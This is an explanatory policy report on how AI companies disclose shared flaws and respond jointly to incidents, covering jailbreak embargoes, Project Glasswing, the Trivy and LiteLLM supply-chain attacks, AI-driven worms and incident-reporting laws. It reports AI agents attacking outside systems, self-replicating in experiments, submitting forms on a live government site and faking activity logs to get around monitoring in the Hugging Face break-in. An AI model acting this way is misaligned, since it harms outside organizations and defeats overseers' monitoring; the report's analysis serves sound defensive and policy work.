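Security researchers have a standard process, coordinated disclosure, for telling vendors about a flaw before the public learns of it. With several vendors, it goes roughly as follows:

1. A finder confirms that the flaw is real and works out which other products may have it. The finder can write to each vendor or go to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator, such as CERT/CC in the United States, finds the right contact at each vendor and sends all of them the same description. It also passes questions and test results between them.
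3. Everyone agrees to an embargo, a period in which nobody reveals the flaw. The date has to give the slowest important vendor a reasonable chance to finish.
4. The vendors write their fixes, check them against the finder's examples and release them together.
5. The coordinator publishes an advisory that lists the affected products and the available fixes. Full technical details may come later, after customers have had time to install them.

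Embargoes become riskier as more companies join. If each company has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak is about 8% with eight companies and 53% with 75. The coordinator therefore has to leave out companies that have nothing to fix, even if they would like to know.

CERT/CC's handling of the two jailbreaks followed this process only loosely. It notified five developers on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25, which gave most of the companies 50 days but X 17. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services, but its vendor list contains a statement only from DeepSeek, which considered the problem an ordinary jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw. Customers of the other companies couldn't tell from the list whether their provider had fixed anything.

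Deadlines are also getting shorter. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws its models find in other people's software, maintainers have had 90 days. From January 2027 they will have 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for the rest, and 7 for any flaw attackers are already using. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

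The new policy would normally let Anthropic share details once a patch comes out, even before the deadline. With a flaw like the copied server code, the first project to release a patch would let Anthropic share details while other projects were still vulnerable. Anthropic makes an exception for patterns that affect many projects, and aims to give every maintainer the necessary information and support before the finding becomes public. The exception is sensible, but the policy doesn't specify how many projects count as "many" or what happens if one never finishes its patch.

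### When there is no complete patch

Disclosure normally ends with a patch that removes the flaw, but an AI provider often can't write one. It can block the wording of a known attack, add a filter or train the model to resist, but a slightly different attack may still get through. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising at a roughly steady rate as participants made more attempts.

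It is also hard to confirm that a fix works. Attacks that had beaten a model often failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model, so one failed attempt proves little. A provider can only show that an attack succeeds less often than before. If a fix cuts the success rate from 50% to 5%, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Companies have to agree on an acceptable success rate and on how many attempts to test before they can declare a shared flaw fixed.

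Publishing the details of a vulnerability has fewer benefits for AI models than for ordinary software. Software customers learn that they need to install an update, but customers of a model that runs on the provider's servers have nothing to install, and a working attack is more useful to attackers than to them. Outside researchers still need enough detail to check the provider's claims. For open-weight models the problem is permanent, because the developer can release a safer version but can't withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

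Dziemian and colleagues found a reasonable compromise on disclosure. They gave participating AI companies the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the complete set to government AI institutes in the UK and the US. They published general descriptions and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. But under this arrangement, a company may not see an attack first used on a competitor's model, even though the best of those attacks transfer widely. A joint response could close this gap by letting each company run the others' attacks through a trusted intermediary.

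Many companies aren't ready to receive a report. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) classifies only 16% of vendors as proactive, meaning they specify which AI problems they accept reports about. Another 44% do not mention AI in their policies, and 39% either reject AI-related reports or offer no way to submit one.

Disclosure policies can also differ within one company. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* contrasts Anthropic's closed program for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with its more open one for hacking. In the hacking program, researchers can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and may publish it after coordinating the timing. A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement with one developer may be unable to warn other developers.

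### One report for several developers

In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a better way to report flaws that affect several general-purpose AI systems, arguing that existing reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable. The follow-up paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), presents an open-source reporting system based on that idea.

The team first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields, but most asked for little about the AI product beyond the model's name. Developers said they also needed the version, the location, and whether the person had used a website, a direct connection to the model or another company's product. Eight of the 12 reporting systems coordinated with other organizations in some way, but recipients did not share reports by default. A researcher who found a flaw in six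 companies' models therefore had to work out where to send six different reports.

With FLARE-AI, the researcher fills in one form, which has six required fields and further questions that depend on earlier answers. The system then produces a standardized, machine-readable report. The researcher can send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, or download it and handle the rest privately.

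Early uptake is promising but hard to measure. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations and developed the system with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, CERT/CC and others, some of which have committed to receiving reports. A demo is online. The paper does not show that a report sent through the system has led several developers to fix the same flaw, which would be the best evidence that it works.

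FLARE-AI would still help activate a joint response. If three developers receive a report with the same description and version details on the same day, they can quickly count how many of them have the flaw. They could then discuss it through the Frontier Model Forum's channel, which already covers vulnerabilities. But receiving the report doesn't commit them to fixing the flaw together or keeping it secret until all of them have fixed it.

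The idea of adapting software disclosure to AI is older than both papers. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed an adjudication process to decide which reports describe a valid flaw. Companies would still need a similar process, because providers may disagree about whether an unexpected answer is a flaw or acceptable behavior.

### Project Glasswing

A model's capabilities can also prompt a joint response before any incident. In April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic held back a public release and, through an effort it called Project Glasswing, gave about 50 organizations access so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model.

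Project Glasswing fits the definition of a joint response fairly well. Many organizations did the repair work under an agreed arrangement, and keeping the model from the public served as containment. Unusually, one company decided by itself that the danger was great enough to justify this. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the project as a lesson in how to respond when models cross important capability thresholds. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which gave the partners a rough deadline.

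A month into the project, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July.

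Fixes for vulnerabilities have come much more slowly than discoveries. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%, as fixed by November 2. Another 4,866 were with the software's maintainers.

The 0.6% figure makes the project look worse than it is. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that nobody has reported to a maintainer, so they could not have been fixed. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, on its dashboard for the same date. The ledger's number may be lower partly because Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only after its disclosure window closes. Both counts cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source software, not the 129,000 flaws that its partners found.

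Even by Anthropic's figures, the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May 22 totals of 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

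The main shortage is of people to check each finding, write a report, and design and test a fix. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. When Anthropic began sending more findings without checking them first, maintainers had to check them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by early November and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

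Companies that work on their own code have done better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Business customers used a related Anthropic product, which ran on an already public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The danger the project has averted is harder to measure. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. This suggests that most weren't urgent, but the count excludes flaws that are still secret and doesn't measure how many attacks the patches prevented. Garrity also reports that the ledger's duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, and takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws. If so, attackers can find them too, and a long embargo offers less protection than before.

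An activation rule based on capability should therefore account for repair capacity. If maintainers can fix three flaws a day, sending them 21 a day mostly lengthens the queue, and they may spend their time on minor flaws while a critical one waits. The companies could send the most dangerous flaws first, limit the rest to what each project can handle, and pay for engineers to help. Anthropic has taken some of these steps, including support for an open-source security program, but the number of unpatched flaws has kept rising.

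## Harm that spreads from one organization to another

An unfixed flaw is much more dangerous if the first victim holds something that lets an attacker into another organization, because the harm can then spread from one organization to the next. Early on, the number of organizations already hurt is a poor guide to how many will be, so the people deciding on a joint response also need to know how fast the harm is spreading and whether the organization where it began can still stop it.

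### Routes between organizations

Many businesses build products on a provider's model, so a bad update can reach all of them on the same day, but the provider can also reverse the update for everyone at once.

Faults in shared software and cloud services also spread to many customers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart properly and their owners had to repair them by hand.

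An AI agent can harm another organization by acting on its systems. In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, began attacking other people's software projects. It targeted at least seven, including some from Microsoft and Datadog, and ran its own code in at least six, according to StepSecurity. The account described itself as an autonomous agent powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That may exaggerate its autonomy, since BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* describes an attacker who used an AI agent to find and target victims at scale. Agents have also acted on outside systems during a provider's own tests. In one case, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

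Finally, thieves can use what they take from one organization against another. Stolen credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) keep working until they expire or somebody cancels them, even if the first victim has removed the attacker. Stolen model weights are worse in this respect because nobody can cancel them.

### How one token exposed thousands of organizations

A series of attacks in early 2026 combined an agent, shared software and stolen credentials. The attacks began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for security flaws, and spread to LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services. The dates below come from SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

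| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | An attacker, which SOCRadar identifies as hackerbot-claw, takes a token from Trivy's automated systems |
| March 1 | Aqua replaces its credentials but misses some |
| March 19 | TeamPCP, a criminal group, uses the remaining access to release a malicious version of Trivy |
| March 20 | Aqua publishes safe versions and advice |
| March 22 | The attacker is back in Aqua's systems and releases more malicious versions |
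| March 24 | Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appear on PyPI, the main registry of Python software |
| March 27 | Two malicious versions of another Python package, Telnyx, follow |

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their code, and they believe the attackers reached them through it. The malicious versions of both programs collected credentials from the computers that ran them. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers can then use any publishing tokens they find to compromise more packages, and the cycle continues as long as it yields new credentials.

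Sources disagree about how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives two hours and 32 minutes and counts over 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the downloads better. It implies about 780 downloads a minute, a little under half of LiteLLM's usual 1,700, which is consistent with PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations automatically fetch the newest version. The shorter time would imply nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the usual rate.

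The number of organizations affected is even less certain. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) puts it at more than 2,500, with about 434,000 potentially exposed pipelines (automated systems that build and test software). CloudSEK reconstructed these figures and warns that exposure does not confirm compromise. The figures also have more to do with Trivy than with LiteLLM, although SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* and other headlines named LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organizations and found that 95% had been exposed before March 24, when the malicious LiteLLM versions came out.

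Some victims then exposed other organizations. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, the attackers used Trivy to take a key to the European Commission's cloud accounts on March 19. The Commission noticed on March 24 and secured the key the next day. By then the attackers had copied data from a web hosting service used by 42 of the Commission's own clients and at least 29 other EU bodies. Those other bodies could have lost data however careful they were with Trivy themselves.

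The attacks also reached AI companies through a shared supplier. Mercor, which provides training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects, according to The Next Web (2026).

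The best time for a joint response was probably March 20. By then the companies knew that thieves had been collecting credentials from Trivy's users, and the malicious versions of LiteLLM would not be released for another four days. Because some of Trivy's users published popular software, the incident could have met a threshold based on spread, even though too little damage was known to meet one based on harm so far.

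### A simple model of spread

Suppose each affected organization affects R others on average. One initial victim affects R organizations, those affect R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives 2 organizations at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in the model the harm keeps spreading until something brings R below 1.

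Two cascades can therefore look the same at first and end very differently. If three organizations have just been hit and none has yet passed the harm on, the model predicts another three victims at R = 0.5 and another 27 at R = 0.9. Organizations that waited for ten victims before responding would usually be right not to respond at R = 0.5, but they would be late at R = 0.9.

The model also shows when acting together is worth the money. The next table gives the effect of a response that lowers R by 0.1 from the start.

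| R without a response | Expected total | Expected total with R lowered by 0.1 | Organizations spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

A small reduction in R is worth most when R is close to 1. If each victim loses $2 million, the response averts about $0.7 million in losses at R = 0.5 and $10 million at R = 0.9. Only the second figure is more than the $5 million that a joint response cost in the earlier examples.

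R does not include time, so a rule also needs a measure of speed. If R is 2 and each step takes a day, waiting three days multiplies the number of new victims by eight. If each step takes a month, the companies have time to spend those three days checking the evidence.

Nobody can measure R on the first day, and a quiet start is only weak evidence that R is low. Even at R = 1.5, about 42% of cascades die out by themselves if the number of organizations each victim affects varies at random (following a Poisson distribution). Engineers can instead check which credentials the first victims hold. Of the 2,188 organizations in SOCRadar's data, 55 had exposed tokens for Docker, a service for distributing software, and 184 had exposed one type of GitHub token. Most of the organizations probably had no way to pass the harm on, but a few could have passed it to thousands of others.

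Companies can also lower R before an incident happens. PyPI recommends that developers wait, for example three days, before installing a new release, and the FBI's July alert *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) suggests seven. If R were 1.2 and this wait halved it to 0.6, the expected total number of affected organizations would fall from unlimited to 2.5. Waiting can also delay security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to exempt them.

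### Where the average misleads

You learn almost nothing by calculating R after a cascade has ended. In a cascade with a single start, every organization except the first received the harm from one other. If 2,188 organizations are affected, R must be 2,187/2,188, or about 0.9995, whether one supplier harmed all the others directly or the harm passed along a chain. Responders should concentrate on the supplier in the first case, but in a chain, fixing the first organization achieves nothing once the harm has spread to the next.

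Averages also hide hubs, which are organizations connected to very many others. Suppose 99 of every 100 organizations pass harm to nobody and the other passes it to 50. R is 0.5, so an incident is expected to harm 2 organizations in total. But an incident that starts at a random organization will stop there 99% of the time, and the remaining 1% of incidents will reach at least 50 others. A rule for joint responses should therefore depend on which organizations have been hit as well as how many. Malicious code in a widely used library should be enough for an alert even if the library's developers are the only confirmed victims.

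The number of vulnerable organizations is also limited. As more of them are hit or fix their systems, each new victim can spread the harm to fewer others, and R falls. A cascade that starts at R = 2 won't keep doubling forever, but it may reach most of the vulnerable organizations before it stops.

### Programs that spread themselves

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Older worms relied on a fixed set of flaws, so people could stop one by fixing those flaws. The University of Toronto-led study *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm that used an AI model to work out a separate attack for each computer. The model had open weights and could run on a single graphics chip, so the worm could run it on computers it had taken over and did not depend on any AI company.

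The researchers released the worm 15 times in a sealed network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days without intervening each time. On average, it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning seven rounds of copying from the original. The number of infected machines grew steadily at first, then more slowly as the worm ran out of easy targets.

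This is strong evidence that a small model can drive a self-spreading attack, but weak evidence about how far one would get outside a laboratory. Every machine had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The runs shared a central pool of chips, which may have sped up the spread. All 33 machines also belonged to one imaginary company, so the experiment did not measure how easily the worm would pass from one organization to another.

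Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm read the public descriptions of these flaws and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Companies that publish the details of a shared flaw may therefore have only days before a program like this can exploit it.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) tested whether models could break into vulnerable computers and copy model weights onto them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than its own, so the next round of attacks would depend on how well Qwen could hack. A small version of Qwen succeeded 33% of the time. If each copy tried two similar targets, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, would be 0.66, and the expected total would be about 3 machines. With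 four targets, R would be 1.32, and the spread would have no limit in this calculation. R therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate, and a program can easily keep trying. Both experiments date from the first half of 2026, and newer models are better at hacking.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call the Toronto result more concerning than the summer's break-ins. That is debatable, since the break-ins reached real companies and the worm never left its test network. But they are right that the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what other people's copies are doing, which is why they want incident reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy AI. A joint response that included only the large providers could miss such a worm.

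This kind of spread does not require AI. The FBI's alert lists Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm used by TeamPCP that spread through software registries by stealing credentials. It affected two OpenAI employees, according to *FBI* (Paganini, 2026).

### Can the first organization stop it alone?

A cascade calls for a joint response only if the organization where it started can't contain it. A test for this is to imagine that the organization immediately switches off or withdraws everything it controls, and then ask whether the harm would stop spreading and who would still have repairs to make.

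| Case | Does the spread stop? | Who still has to act | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad update to a model that the provider hosts | Yes | Mainly the provider | One company |
| CrowdStrike's 2024 update | Yes | The owner of each crashed computer | One company, with help for its customers |
| Trivy and LiteLLM | No, because thieves have the credentials | Everyone whose credentials they took | Joint response |
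| A worm like the one in Toronto | No | The owner of each infected machine | Joint response |

Companies need to act together when one organization's delay puts others at risk. For example, a software project that is slow to replace a stolen publishing token may infect all of its users. A joint response is not justified just because many people have repairs to make. After CrowdStrike's failure, an airline that was slow to repair its computers did not crash anyone else's. The EU's definition of a large-scale incident similarly covers disruption that exceeds one country's capacity to handle it.

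Amazon, GitHub, PyPI and the AI providers could have done much of the work in a joint response to the Trivy attack, because whoever issues a credential can usually cancel it. The response would not have needed 2,500 participants. For example, SOCRadar found exposed OpenAI keys at 157 organizations. OpenAI could cancel those keys once somebody sent it a list, but canceling them without warning would break the products that relied on them. The group would have to agree on how much notice to give, knowing that thieves could use the keys in the meantime.

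*AI Security Priorities* offers some support for preparing a response in advance. The experts consulted for the agenda ranked response plans suited to AI supply chains third among all priorities for cost-effectiveness. Without such a plan, Aqua and LiteLLM hired different forensic firms, Sygnia and Mandiant respectively. PyPI helped the maintainers of LiteLLM and Telnyx, but only after contacting them about malware already in their packages.

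The test should not rely only on what the first organization believes. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1 and later found that the attackers still had access. It announced that it had contained the March 19 attack within about three hours, but the attackers returned three days later. To its credit, Aqua published these mistakes, but anyone who had accepted its first assessment would have decided that no joint response was necessary. It would be better to ask the organization for a list of every credential the attacker could have reached and the date each was cancelled. If it can't produce one, other organizations should assume that the harm can still spread.

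### Whether an outage is a safety incident

Suppose a provider's models go down for six hours and 50,000 businesses lose part of their service. The effects are widespread, but the outage may not be an AI safety incident.

The argument for counting an outage as an AI incident is that people can get hurt when a system they rely on stops. A clinic that uses a model to sort urgent messages may miss one during an outage, leaving the patient no better off than if the model had sorted it wrongly. Excluding outages could also hide how dependent the economy has become on a few providers. Some trackers already define AI incidents broadly. The automated incident monitor that produced OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) classed the attack as an AI incident because it exposed credentials and potentially gave access to other organizations' systems, even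 though this didn't require a model to malfunction.

Most outages, however, have ordinary causes, such as a power failure or a wrong network setting, and engineers can fix them without knowing anything about AI safety. Counting every outage would add many false alarms to a rule that already has to deal with thousands of odd episodes. It could also discourage providers from switching off a dangerous model. When a provider shuts down a model that is attacking other companies, the provider's own customers lose service, and a rule that counted this as a second incident would penalize the provider for stopping the attack.

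The second argument is stronger for outages in general, but it does not cover those that injure people. An outage should count as a safety incident if losing the AI system causes serious harm, or if an AI system's behavior caused the outage. A large number of customers offline should not be enough. Even when an outage does count, competitors usually have nothing to contain, so the provider can restore service and tell its customers what happened without help from competitors.

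An exception is an outage that threatens to bring down other providers. Suppose three companies carry 40%, 35% and 25% of the traffic, and the largest fails. If half of its customers switch and divide equally between the other two, the second company's load rises by 29% and the third's by 40%. If the third has only 30% spare capacity, it may fail too and send its customers to the second. The second and third companies would therefore have good reason to agree on which services, such as hospitals and emergency lines, get capacity first.

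## Legal duties and public interest as triggers

Competitors that agree to serve hospitals first during an outage are deciding for themselves what the public needs. A government could instead make that decision by passing a law that requires several companies to act together. The main AI laws in California, New York and the EU don't require joint action, but they do require a developer to report certain incidents to an authority.

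### What California requires

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A copy of the law in an online archive, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
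- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

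An earlier draft used a figure of more than 100 deaths, according to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis. The final figure is lower and includes serious injuries. But other amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a later Assembly analysis.

The harm requirement leaves large gaps. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and use them to commit $900 million of fraud. The developer would probably not have to report the theft, because the enacted wording on stolen weights requires death or bodily injury, and the fraud is below the $1 billion needed for a catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues, however, read the law as covering thefts that damage property. If criminals used a model in two separate attacks that each seriously injured 30 people, neither attack would reach the threshold of 50 people.

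Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If they discover that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state.

### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature first passed covered stolen weights and serious failures of a developer's controls if they gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been killed or injured. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to California's.

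The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

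The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds exact deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to meet the Act's vaguer standard but not these deadlines.

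| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

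The EU has separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026 lawmakers agreed to postpone the main requirements for these systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay doesn't affect the reporting duty for general-purpose models, which is the one most relevant to large AI developers.

### Where a report goes

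None of these laws requires a developer to tell its competitors. Suppose three developers each discover in February 2027 that a flaw in the same tool has led to a loss of control and an injury. Each sends California a report. An official might notice that the reports match, and under SB 53 the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. But the law does not mention passing them to other developers, and the public cannot get them through a records request.

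The state will also produce a yearly summary, without names or details that could reveal trade secrets. A fourth developer that uses the same tool might therefore not hear of the problem until January 2028, about eleven months later, and even then might not know which tool was at fault.

Parts of these laws cover how developers respond to incidents as well as how they report them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. But each SB 53 framework is one company's plan, and the Commission's power applies to one provider at a time. If the Commission ordered three providers to fix the same flaw, each could comply without speaking to the other two.

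*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats frontier AI development as a "security-critical" sector, alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life-science research. It would give governments a larger role through a legally mandated regime in which reporting leads to government action against the threat. That is closer to a joint response, though one between a developer and the state. The proposal covers incidents after deployment, so it might have missed this summer's break-ins, which began in tests.

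AI companies could still use the legal duties in their own activation rule. For example, each company could agree that when it files a report with any authority, it will also send the other companies an alert naming the type of incident and any shared component. Its lawyers will already have decided that the incident is serious, so this would require little extra judgment. However, companies might become more reluctant to conclude that an incident is reportable. Flaws in the legal definitions would also affect the alerts, and the Hugging Face breach exposed one.

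### The Hugging Face breach and the reporting threshold

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

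The officials were clearly right about the incident categories that require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The provision on deception is less clear. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like a way of getting around monitoring. SB 53 exempts deceptive behavior only in evaluations designed to elicit it, and this evaluation tested hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption did not apply. The state could reply that the deception did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, a standard that leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

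If experienced officials and lawyers can disagree about this weeks later, an on-call engineer won't be able to settle it overnight. An activation rule should use simpler facts, such as whether an agent altered its logs or reached a system outside the company.

SB 53 is only partly designed to be updated as threats change, although Newsom's office defended it on that basis. From 2027, a state department must review three of the law's definitions every year: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The required review doesn't include "critical safety incident", so the department can recommend changes to who has to report without considering what they have to report.

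Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Since the breach, OpenAI's leaders have called for strengthening SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the breach, even though it fell below the reporting threshold.

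GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, reports that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The result may have been different there because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. However, the Act applies to models that a provider has put on the market, and OpenAI said that the attack involved both a public model and an unreleased one. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument that it owed no report.

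### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that existing regimes do not reliably ensure that developers report serious incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The table below lists the brief's seven recommendations and the main benefit each could have for a joint response.

| Recommendation | Benefit for a joint response |
|---|---|
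| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Earlier warnings, though many more of them |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Authorities would hear about break-ins that start in tests |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Other companies wouldn't have to rely on the developer's account |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer | A victim would know whom to call |
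| Specify what data developers must preserve | Companies could still compare logs weeks later |
| Pilot safe harbors for candid, early reports | Companies would have less reason to delay |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow-up checks and the sharing of lessons | Developers with the same weakness would learn of it |

Tracing agents may be the most useful of these in the first hours of an incident. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). For those five days, the public did not know which company could explain the attack. Companies cannot properly start a joint response if the victim does not know which developer to include.

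Including near misses is more controversial. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts them as incidents, and lists uses for the reports such as finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. The Frontier Model Forum worries about the volume of reports and would keep most of them in voluntary channels.

If companies had to report all 20,000 odd episodes in the earlier example, about ten officials could read them in a year, spending an hour on each. Recognizing the 20 that matter would be harder, particularly if each report described only one company's view of the problem. A short standard form listing the name and version of every component would help more than a long narrative.

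Under GovAI's recommendations, a developer could report an incident promptly, cooperate with an investigation and share its lessons three months later without ever helping a competitor contain the same failure.

### Washington's new reporting channels

US federal policy moved quickly in autumn 2026, mostly through voluntary measures. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord concerns controls inside each company and does not commit the companies to respond to incidents together. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes another voluntary text, from the White House and leading AI companies, as a path toward self-regulation that leaves open several questions about governing frontier AI.

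In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice copy of the form, but the copy had failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to disclose such incidents "immediately" and to repair any damage without delay, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

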